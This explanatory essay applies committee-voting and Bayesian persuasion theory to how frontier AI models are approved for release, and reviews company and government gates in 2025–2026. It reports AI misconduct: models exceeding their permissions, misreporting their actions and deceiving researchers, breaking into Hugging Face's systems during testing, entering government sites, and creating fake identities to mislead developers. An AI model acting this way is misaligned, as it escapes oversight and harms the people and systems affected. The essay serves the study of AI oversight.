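# Should one demanding reviewer decide whether a frontier AI model is released? The committee dictatorship theorem and AI deployment gates

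## What does it mean to approve an AI model under uncertainty?

A deployment gate is a point at which an AI model cannot be released until some person or body approves it. Nobody knows for certain whether the model is safe when the decision is made. The developer, the company that wants its model released, argues for approval. The reviewers, meaning everyone whose judgment counts at the gate, want to release safe models and hold back unsafe ones, but they differ over how sure they need to be. The gate therefore needs a rule for combining their judgments into one decision.

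Economists have long studied decisions like this, usually those made by juries, drug regulators or legislatures. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, the Oxford economist D. Carlos Akkar (2025) proved that a committee facing a lobbyist does best to let its most demanding member decide. The committee votes on a policy whose benefit is unknown, and the lobbyist wants the policy enacted whether it is good or bad. If we replace the policy with an AI model and the lobbyist with the model's developer, the theorem becomes a proposal to let the most demanding reviewer decide whether the model is released.

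Real deployment gates involve more parties than that. The developer trains the model and runs most of the tests on it. Safety staff, executives and the board may each have a say over release. Outside the company, independent evaluators may examine the model, and a government may have the power to stop it. Some of these parties hold a veto, meaning they can block a release but can't approve it alone, and others can only advise. Most of the people an unsafe model would harm have no say in the decision. Reviewers get evidence through information provision, where the developer produces it and shows it to them, and information acquisition, where they gather it themselves using their own resources. A rule that increases one can reduce the other.

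### Beliefs, errors and the break-even point

A reviewer starts with a prior belief, the probability she assigns to the model being safe before she sees any test results. After a test, she uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior belief. If 50 of 100 models are safe, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time for safe and unsafe models alike, then 40 safe models and 10 unsafe ones pass. A reviewer who sees a pass should therefore raise her belief from 0.5 to 40/50, or 0.8, and one who sees a fail should lower it to 0.2.

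Whatever she then does, she can go wrong in two ways. A false approval releases an unsafe model, and a false block stops a safe one. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, a survey of the economic theory, attach a personal cost to each mistake and note that only the ratio of the two costs matters for how a member decides. Akkar uses the same idea with one of the costs set to 1. A reviewer gains *u* if a safe model goes out, loses 1 if an unsafe one does, and gets nothing either way from blocking. If she puts the probability of safety at *r*, approval is worth on average

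*r* × *u* − (1 − *r*) × 1.

This equals zero when *r* = 1/(1 + *u*), which is her break-even belief, *t*. She prefers to block when *r* is below *t* and to approve when it is above. *t* is 0.6 when *u* = 2/3 and 0.8 when *u* = 1/4. For a reviewer who thinks an unsafe release is 99 times as bad as a safe release is good, *t* is 0.99.

Two reviewers can therefore read the same test report, agree that the model is safe with probability 0.7, agree on what harm would look like, and still vote differently. Li and Suen also allow members to start from different priors. Akkar gives everyone the same prior, so his reviewers disagree only about stakes. Both kinds of disagreement are likely at a real gate, and it can be hard to tell which one explains a given vote.

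The theory allows only two states, safe and unsafe, but a real model is harmless in most uses and perhaps dangerous in a few. It is sensible to follow Li and Suen, who define the good state as one in which the proposed change is better than the status quo. A model is then "safe" if releasing it is better than holding it back.

### What makes one test better than another

By the standard definition, one test is more informative than another if every decision maker, whatever her stakes, does at least as well with it. The statistician David Blackwell showed around 1950 that this holds exactly when anyone with the better test's result could reproduce the worse test by adding noise. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares the 80% test above with one that is right only 60% of the time. Reversing the 80% test's result at random one time in three produces the 60%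 test, but no amount of processing turns the 60% test back into the 80% test.

The weaker test moves a belief of 0.5 only to 0.6 or 0.4. The higher value is just enough to satisfy a reviewer whose break-even belief is 0.6, but the test can never satisfy one who needs 0.8.

Better tests spread the reviewer's beliefs farther apart, but no test shifts them on average. A test sorts the 100 models into those that pass and those that fail, without changing how many are safe. Half the models pass, and 80% of those are safe, while only 20% of the half that fail are safe. The average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the probability of safety the reviewer started with. The same holds for any test whose design she understands. If she expected a test to make her more confident on average, she should already have been more confident.

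Many pairs of tests have no ranking. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with two states, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, and a test may be better on one and worse on the other. Suppose a second test passes every safe model but catches only half of the unsafe ones. A pass then raises a reviewer's belief that the model is safe from 0.5 to two-thirds. A reviewer with a break-even belief of 0.75 has no use for this test because she still wouldn't approve the model after a pass, whereas she would after a pass on the 80% test. A lenient reviewer with a break-even belief of 0.3 is better off with the second test because it never leads her to reject a safe model. So "the developer should run better tests" is a clear instruction only for some pairs of tests. For others, which test is better depends on which reviewer the developer has to satisfy.

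### Majority, unanimity and dictatorship

Under most familiar voting rules, a group approves if at least *k* members vote yes. Simple majority sets *k* at just over half the group, and unanimity sets it at the whole group, which gives every reviewer a veto. A dictatorship does not work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a rule under which the group's decision always equals the vote of one individual, chosen beforehand, so the other members' votes have no effect. A plainer name for that individual is "single decider".

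Suppose three reviewers have break-even beliefs of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, see the same evidence, and vote on it without testing further.

| Rule | Shared belief 0.70 | Shared belief 0.85 | Shared belief 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | block | approve | approve |
| Unanimity | block | block | approve |
| Single decider who needs 0.6 | approve | approve | approve |
| Single decider who needs 0.95 | block | block | approve |

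Requiring unanimity and letting the strictest reviewer decide alone produce the same decisions here, because anything that satisfies the strictest reviewer also satisfies the other two. The decisions can differ when reviewers have evidence of their own. If the most lenient reviewer has privately found a serious fault, she can block the release under unanimity, but a single decider can overrule her.

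A rule that requires extra votes for release treats releasing and withholding a model unequally. The encyclopedia entry accepts this inequality when one side has a presumption in its favour, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. A gate that withholds a model until enough reviewers approve it contains a presumption against release.

A dictator here is a single decider who rules on one question, under a procedure that the group may have good reason to choose. The term does not refer to a political regime. Akkar's theorem is also different from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the best-known result involving a dictator. Arrow asked how to combine individual rankings into a group ranking. He proved that with more than two options, no procedure meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, including that there is no dictator. Arrow's theorem does not apply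 to a gate, because a gate offers only two options, approve or block.

Arrow's dictator also needs less power than Akkar's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) applies the term to anyone whose strict preferences the group always shares, even by accident. Its example is Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and copies whoever sits closest to him on a committee of three, so he is always in the majority. He counts as a dictator even though he controls nothing, whereas Akkar's dictator makes the decision. Arrow makes the absence of a dictator one of his requirements, while Akkar judges dictatorship by the decisions it leads to.

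### Persuasion with honest evidence

A developer that supplies the evidence can partly choose which tests the reviewers see. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a party can gain from that choice alone if it reports every result truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

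The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if an investigation settled the facts beyond doubt. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones look guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she knows that half of the people it incriminates are guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, because the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

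The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases because the judge's beliefs must average 0.3. She convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, so the conviction rate times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. He reaches the 60% limit when her belief is exactly 0.5 every time she convicts and zero every time she acquits, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The investigation did not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Had she acquitted everyone without an investigation, she would have judged 70 of 100 defendants correctly. With it, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is again 70. Honest evidence from an interested party can therefore fail to improve decisions, even when the person who receives it reasons correctly.

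If a stricter judge needed a probability of 0.8 to convict, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead her to convict 37.5 defendants in 100 on average, the 30 guilty ones and 7.5 innocent ones. The investigation he designed for the first judge would get no convictions from her, because it never raises her belief in a defendant's guilt above 0.5. Robertson similarly concludes that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion when a judge gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, even if her aversion is extreme, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate it.

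Neither the judge's nor the prosecutor's payoffs count the innocent people who go to prison as parties in their own right. Lauwers and Van Cayseele (2018), in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?*, raise this objection to the example and point out that a judge who worried about these people might produce different outcomes. The objection also applies to AI. A reviewer's loss of 1 has to represent harm to people outside the review, and if she feels only part of that harm, her break-even belief will be too low from their point of view.

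The example also assumes commitment, meaning that the prosecutor fixes his test in advance and publishes the result whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation in some settings. Their clearest case is drug trials, where a company must submit the trial's design to the regulator before gathering data, and departing from the design invalidates the study. A developer that could run ten safety tests and show reviewers only the most flattering result would not meet the assumption.

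When several people vote on approval, the voting rule determines which of them the evidence must persuade. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, found that under any rule short of unanimity, a politician can design a test whose different results win over different coalitions. Under simple majority, this may leave most voters worse off. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, studied a persuader who needs every vote. When the evidence for each voter can draw on every voter's circumstances, the persuader leaves the most demanding voters indifferent between yes and no, while the lenient ones benefit.

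### Why reviewers do not simply test for themselves

The judge in the example can only react to the evidence the prosecutor brings her. In Akkar's model, reviewers can also run their own tests after seeing the developer's, but testing is costly for them and costless for the developer. Real developers do bear some testing costs, but testing is easier for them because they already have the model, the computing power and the engineers who know the system. An outside reviewer has to negotiate access, find specialists and often build the tests from scratch. In the model, a more informative test costs the reviewer more, she bears the cost alone, and nobody else sees the result. Li and Suen explain that when committee members collect evidence privately, each tends to leave the effort to the others, and the group gathers too little.

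A reviewer will run a test only if it could change her vote. Suppose her break-even belief, the probability of safety above which she prefers approving to blocking, is 0.8. A false approval is a loss of 1 to her, and running a perfect test is a loss of 0.05. At a belief of 0.85, approving immediately carries a 15% chance of losing 1, so the test is worth 0.15 to her and she runs it. At 0.97, the test is worth only 0.03, so she approves without it. She switches at 0.95, which is her approval threshold, *q*, the probability of safety at which she would approve without further testing. This threshold is never below her break-even belief, and the smaller the loss from testing, the farther above it the threshold is. A developer that raised her belief to 0.85 would have persuaded her that approving is better than blocking, but she would still run her own test before deciding.

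## Who can stop the release of a frontier model today?

Most of the people who can stop the release of a frontier model work for the company that built it. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before releasing one, so the deployment gate is usually a procedure the developer wrote for itself. Governments can step in, mainly after release, and the US government did so in June 2026.

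### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability if it makes an existing threat significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

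Before each release that the rules cover, OpenAI's own staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels set in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for a closer study, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory work by outside specialists. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, which lists the ways serious harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.

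Its power to request more tests adds some information acquisition to a process that otherwise relies on information provision. But the people who run the extra tests are often OpenAI employees too. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

The group's recommendation does not bind anyone. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive can also decide without hearing from the group, since OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". He appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person's judgment can determine the group's advice.

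The board of directors sits above him. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This power is broader than a veto because the wording does not limit the board to reversing approvals.

Suppose, for illustration, that testing is over and that the chair of the advisory group has a break-even belief of 0.9, the board 0.75 and the chief executive 0.6. If everyone puts the probability that the model is safe at 0.8, the chair recommends against release, the chief executive approves it, and the board has no reason to object. At 0.7 the chief executive still approves, but the board would reverse the decision if it took up the case. The board's standard therefore matters only when directors are willing to reopen a decision. The chair's standard never decides the outcome, although overruling her may be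 awkward for the chief executive, especially as employees can ask for a summary of what the group recommended.

When it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the advisory group makes the final decision. It can therefore make a model subject to release review, but it cannot block the release.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its definition of severe harm is much wider than the first document's, and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also adds two dangers, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. OpenAI commits not to release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable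 level, and it must write down why the risk is acceptable for each model it releases.

The company also says it has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The burden is therefore on showing that a model is below the threshold, at least when the company decides which safeguards the model needs.

None of this changed who decides whether a model is released. OpenAI refers readers back to the 2025 rulebook for the details of who approves a release. The only new overseer is the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which supervises these risks for EU purposes.

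Larger changes began in August, after two events. OpenAI concluded that Astra, its forthcoming top model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. During a test, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do and so had not been running the new monitoring on it. OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It also made continuous monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

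Under the new monitoring, the process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This rule favors stopping more strongly than anything in the release procedure, where an unresolved doubt goes to the chief executive, who may accept the risk.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month. In its 2025 rulebook, OpenAI had said it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. When it announced the rewrite, it already suspected that Astra had reached it.

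OpenAI has also been adding gates that apply before release. For Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend, that could block even internal use. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was describing separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Hugging Face breach shows why the earlier stages matter, because the model did its damage during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

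It is less clear who now produces the evidence. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Several senior safety staff did leave. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused work. If he is right, researchers can make it harder for the chief executive to approve a release, even though they have no formal power to block one.

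### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, staff wrote up a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then jointly decided whether to release it. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors, before going ahead. If approval needs both signatures, either executive can veto the release.

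Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff must prepare a safety case when a model reaches a capability level that the company considers dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance committee must find the argument adequate before the model's general release.

| Company | Who produces the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can block |
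|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 rules, with 2026 additions) | Its staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board, by reversing the decision |
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | Its staff | Staff and outside experts who comment on the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two, by refusing to agree |
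| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Its staff | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance body | No separate veto holder named |

All three companies produce most of the evidence themselves and make the final decision internally. The people closest to the evidence depend for their jobs on the people who make that decision. This makes them different from the reviewers in Akkar's theorem, who have no obligations to the lobbyist, though it doesn't make them lenient.

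### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October as scheduled. Its own researchers had objected, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

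The two tests that counted most measured whether the model stayed within its permissions and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain said that it did worse than its predecessor on both (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's original story, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, where a model that oversteps its permissions and misreports its actions is also hardest to catch.

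Under OpenAI's release rules, a model with High or Critical cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI counts deception in testing as evidence that these safeguards are inadequate, although deception is not itself one of the three dangers that trigger the rules. GPT-6 Astra was already at the Critical level, so its stronger successor would very probably have needed the same safeguards.

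It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but the Associated Press did not say who made it or mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's rules, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated. The researchers who objected had no formal power to block the release, but they supplied evidence and an argument that someone in the leadership acted on.

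Comparing the model with its predecessor fits Li and Suen's idea of judging a release against the status quo. OpenAI's status quo was a product line with GPT-6 Astra at the top. Customers already had a very capable model, so they lost relatively little when OpenAI held back a more deceptive one.

The decision was probably also easier than usual for OpenAI. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It was also under political pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites, and its president was due at a White House meeting the next day. But the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The episode is good evidence that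 OpenAI's leaders will sometimes listen to their researchers, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival were ahead and they had nothing else to sell.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model, but thought it deeply worrying that a private company was making that decision at all. He argued that developers have strong financial reasons to release their best model, and that a trailing competitor may be less careful. He also pointed out that OpenAI intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Outsiders therefore had to trust the company to fix the faults in the next version.

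On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson noted that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute's Robert Kirk found the behaviour concerning anyway, because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

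One model did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests and was not released. Another did worse than its predecessors on the institute's tests, but those results came out after its release. Because the tests and their timing differed, these outcomes don't prove that OpenAI applied a double standard. However, OpenAI could act on its own results, while the institute could only publish its findings.

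### Voluntary review in the United States

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days. In August, officials completed the framework for carrying out the arrangement but did not publish it. Axios wrote that month that OpenAI and Anthropic had to go through a federal review whose details were not public.

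On paper, the government's role under the order is only advisory. It can examine a model and give the developer its opinion, and the developer may still release the model. The order does give the government a chance to acquire information, since officials with access can run their own tests. But thirty days is a short time for testing, and the developer chooses whether to take part.

In the same month, an export control directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access later returned. The episode showed that the US government can take a frontier model out of use without any law that requires approval for AI releases, and that a model can still be blocked after it passes the developer's own gate.

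Export-control law governs which goods, software and technical knowledge may reach foreign countries and foreign nationals. Officials apply it to protect national security and foreign policy. It was not designed for deciding whether to release a model, and a reviewer at a deployment gate must answer a wider question. An official using export controls could be very strict about a model that helps a foreign power but give much less weight to one that misleads its users at home, and her veto might not cover some dangers at all.

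### Is this licensing in all but name?

People disagree over whether the voluntary review and the power to suspend models amount to a licensing system. Those who think they do argue that the risk of suspension can push a developer into the review. Suppose waiting for the government's review would cost a developer $80 million in lost sales, and a suspension after release would cost it $500 million. Taking part is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of suspension by more than 16 percentage points, since 16% of $500 million is $80 million. A developer that has just watched a competitor suspend two models may well expect a reduction that large. It would then behave as if it needed a licence, but it would not have the published criteria and right of appeal that usually come with one.

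One argument against treating the executive order as a licensing system is that developers can legally decline the review, whereas a licensing system makes it illegal to release a product without approval. Access also ends after 30 days at most, so officials cannot delay a release indefinitely by failing to reach a conclusion. The order left the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra with OpenAI. Three months after the order, Jackson was still calling for a regulatory framework that would let governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, so he evidently did not think one already existed.

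The second view is right about the law, but the first may be right about how developers behave. Which view better describes the system depends on how often the government is willing to use export controls, and one case is too few to tell. The secrecy of the August framework makes this even harder to judge, because a developer that doesn't know what officials are looking for can't easily design its tests to satisfy them. It may respond by testing more widely or by lobbying officials in private.

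A licensing system would give the government more information as well as more power. Officials now depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them, and a developer with bad news can stay out of a voluntary review. When OpenAI's agents gained access to medical data held by the Australian government, the company seems to have waited weeks before telling officials there, according to Jackson. A licensing authority could refuse approval until it had the evidence it wanted.

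### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before release either, but it gives the European Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.

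If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are broader than those in the US executive order because they combine compulsory access with the ability to block a model. They are also slower than a gate, because the Commission normally acts on a model that is already on the market, and Europeans can keep using it while the Commission gathers evidence. That may be soon enough for a harm that builds up gradually, but withdrawing a model achieves little if it has already helped someone carry out a single catastrophic attack in its first week.

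### Advice, vetoes and single deciders

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's outside evaluators and the UK's AI Security Institute all give advice. The US voluntary review is also advisory, as long as officials don't back it up with export controls. Any of these reviewers may be stricter than the person who decides, but they can affect the outcome only by changing that person's mind or by making it embarrassing to ignore them.

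OpenAI's chief executive is a single decider as long as the board doesn't intervene. The board can reverse his decision to release or withhold a model, so it would become the decider if it reviewed every release. Anthropic's 2025 rules look more like a small committee that must be unanimous, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each veto a release. An internal body decides at Google DeepMind, and whether it has a single decider depends on how its members vote.

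The US government, through export controls, and the European Commission each hold one of several vetoes. They can take a model off the market, but neither can order a developer to release one. Both vetoes usually apply after release, so for the first days or weeks the company alone decides whether the model is available.

OpenAI has a single decider, which is consistent with Akkar's theorem, but it did not choose him for being demanding. He also runs the company, which corresponds to the lobbyist in the theorem.

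## What does the dictatorship theorem say, and why does it hold?

In Akkar's theorem, one committee member decides alone. She has no stake in the developer's success, and the committee chooses her because she is its hardest member to satisfy. Akkar proved that with her in charge, the committee never blocks a safe model, approves no more unsafe models than under any other voting rule, and spends nothing on tests of its own. Akkar posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it in August.

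Earlier economists had mostly studied how committees gather evidence separately from how outsiders supply it, and their advice conflicted. As Akkar recounts, Nicola Persico found in 2004 that rules requiring large majorities often work badly for a committee with no outside source of evidence, because they discourage members from gathering their own. Alonso and Câmara studied voters who depend entirely on a politician's evidence, and found that requiring unanimity can be best because it makes the politician supply more. A committee that both gathers evidence and receives it from outside can't follow both recommendations.

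### The order of play

Everyone starts with the same belief *p* that the model is safe. The developer commits to a free public test, which it can make as accurate or lopsided as it likes. The result moves everyone's belief from *p* to *r*. Each reviewer may then pay for a private test, which moves her belief again.

Finally, the reviewers vote simultaneously, and the voting rule turns their votes into a probability of approval. Akkar defines voting rules very broadly. Reviewers could give the model marks out of ten, some votes could count for more than others, or a lottery could settle close cases. He requires that some combination of votes guarantees approval and another guarantees blocking. Each reviewer must also always have a vote that makes approval as likely as she can make it, and one that makes it as unlikely as she can. He excludes procedures in which reviewers vote in turn and see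 earlier votes.

The proof also needs an assumption about what the reviewers' tests cost. For example, the cost could be proportional to the average squared distance that a test moves a reviewer's belief. A test that will move her from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8 then costs nine times as much as one that will move her to 0.4 or 0.6. Akkar allows a family of such formulas, which economists call uniformly posterior-separable. Under all of them, two tests in a row cost the same on average as one test that combines them, so a reviewer can't save money by splitting up her investigation.

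Everyone acts in their own interest and correctly anticipates what the others will do. If a voting rule leaves several outcomes possible, Akkar assumes the one in which approval is most likely.

### What counts as the best rule

Akkar calls a voting rule dominant if it does at least as well as every other rule on three criteria: how often the committee approves a safe model, how often it blocks an unsafe one, and how little each reviewer can expect to spend on testing. This standard is hard to meet because a rule that reduces false approvals will often increase false blocks. Every reviewer should be content with a dominant rule, whatever weight she gives to each kind of mistake.

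Akkar's formal claim is that no other rule does better on any count than dictatorship by the most demanding member. Other rules can easily tie with it on some counts. If the most lenient reviewer decides alone, for example, the committee still approves every safe model and spends nothing on tests, and does worse only on false approvals. The abstract overstates the result when it describes any other rule as "less likely to enact a good policy", which implies that the most demanding member's dictatorship is strictly better on each count.

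### How the developer persuades a single decider

Akkar first considers a single reviewer, strict or lenient, who decides alone (Lemma 1). The other reviewers have no reason to pay for tests, because their votes have no effect. The decider has a lower threshold *b* and an approval threshold *q*, with her break-even belief *t* between them. Below *b* she blocks without testing. Between *b* and *q* she runs a test, and the test she chooses always takes her belief to exactly *b* or exactly *q*.

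Suppose that *b* is 0.7, *t* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, and that the developer's evidence leaves her belief at 0.75. Her own test will move it to 0.9 a quarter of the time and to 0.7 otherwise, because the results must average 0.75, so the developer has a 25% chance of approval. For any belief *r* between the two thresholds, the chance is (*r* − *b*)/(*q* − *b*).

The developer can do much better by testing on her behalf. If her belief that the model is safe starts at 0.75, the developer could run a test that moves it to either 0.9 or zero. She would then approve with probability 0.75/0.9, or 83%. She blocks the model whether her belief is 0.7 or zero, so the developer gains nothing by leaving probably safe models among those she blocks. It wants every safe model in the group that passes, because each one allows some unsafe models to pass too.

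No other test gives the developer a higher chance of approval. Whatever the decider's belief *r* after seeing the evidence, her chance of approving is at most *r*/*q*. If *r* is below *b*, the chance is zero. If *r* is between *b* and *q*, it is (*r* − *b*)/(*q* − *b*), which is smaller than *r*/*q* whenever *b* is above zero. If *r* is *q* or higher, the chance is 1, and *r*/*q* is at least 1. Since her belief must average *p* whatever test the developer runs, the overall probability of approval cannot exceed *p*/*q*. A test that always leaves her belief at either zero or *q* reaches this limit, because a belief that averages *p* must then equal *q* with probability *p*/*q*.

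A belief of zero means that she is certain the model is unsafe, so no safe model ever fails this test. Of all models, a share *p* are safe and a share *p*/*q* win approval. The difference, *p*/*q* − *p*, is the share that are unsafe and win approval anyway. Dividing by the share that are unsafe, 1 − *p*, gives the false approval rate:

(*p*/*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*].

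The same formula applies to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, it gives 3/7, the rate at which his investigation incriminates innocent defendants.

| Approval threshold *q* | Models approved when *p* = 0.5 | Unsafe models approved when *p* = 0.5 | Unsafe models approved when *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 11% | 100% |
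| 0.95 | 53% | 5% | 47% |

When half of all models are safe, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents far more false approvals than raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. In the last column, where the decider already believes that 90% of models are safe, even a threshold of 0.95 lets unsafe models through. They are only about 5 in every 100 models, but that is almost half of the unsafe ones.

If *p* is already at or above *q*, the developer reveals nothing, because the decider will approve anyway and an informative test could only give her a reason not to. Suppose that 97 models in 100 are safe and her threshold is 0.95. She approves all 100, including the three unsafe ones. A developer with a good enough reputation can therefore win approval from even a strict decider without providing any evidence.

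### A test that nobody runs

In Lemma 1, the decider never runs a test of her own, but her ability to run one makes the developer provide more information. Suppose a reviewer has a break-even belief of 0.8 and an approval threshold of 0.9. If she couldn't test, the developer would only have to raise her belief that the model is safe to 0.8, and when *p* is 0.5 a quarter of the unsafe models would pass. She would also gain nothing from the evidence, as Alonso and Câmara found for any single voter who cannot investigate and would otherwise reject the proposal. Because she can test, the developer has to raise her belief to 0.9, and only 11% of the unsafe models pass.

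Lemma 1 is an instance of a more general result about one persuader and one decision maker. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2023) shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the decision maker gathers no information herself. The persuader can find out for her, at no cost, whatever she would have gone on to find out. Her final beliefs are the same as before, so the persuader loses nothing, and she saves the cost of the test.

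Matysková and Montes also asked who benefits when the decision maker's tests become cheaper. The persuader never benefits, because the decision maker becomes harder to satisfy. With two states and two options, as at Akkar's gate, the decision maker never loses, provided that the persuader has something to gain from persuasion and is not indifferent in certain ways. With more options, she can lose. In one of their examples, she chooses among five actions, some moderate and some extreme, and tends to go further than the persuader would like. Over some range, as her tests become cheaper, the persuader tells her less so that she does not become confident enough to take an extreme action. A reviewer who could also order a limited release or a recall would have more than two options, so cheaper testing might not always help her.

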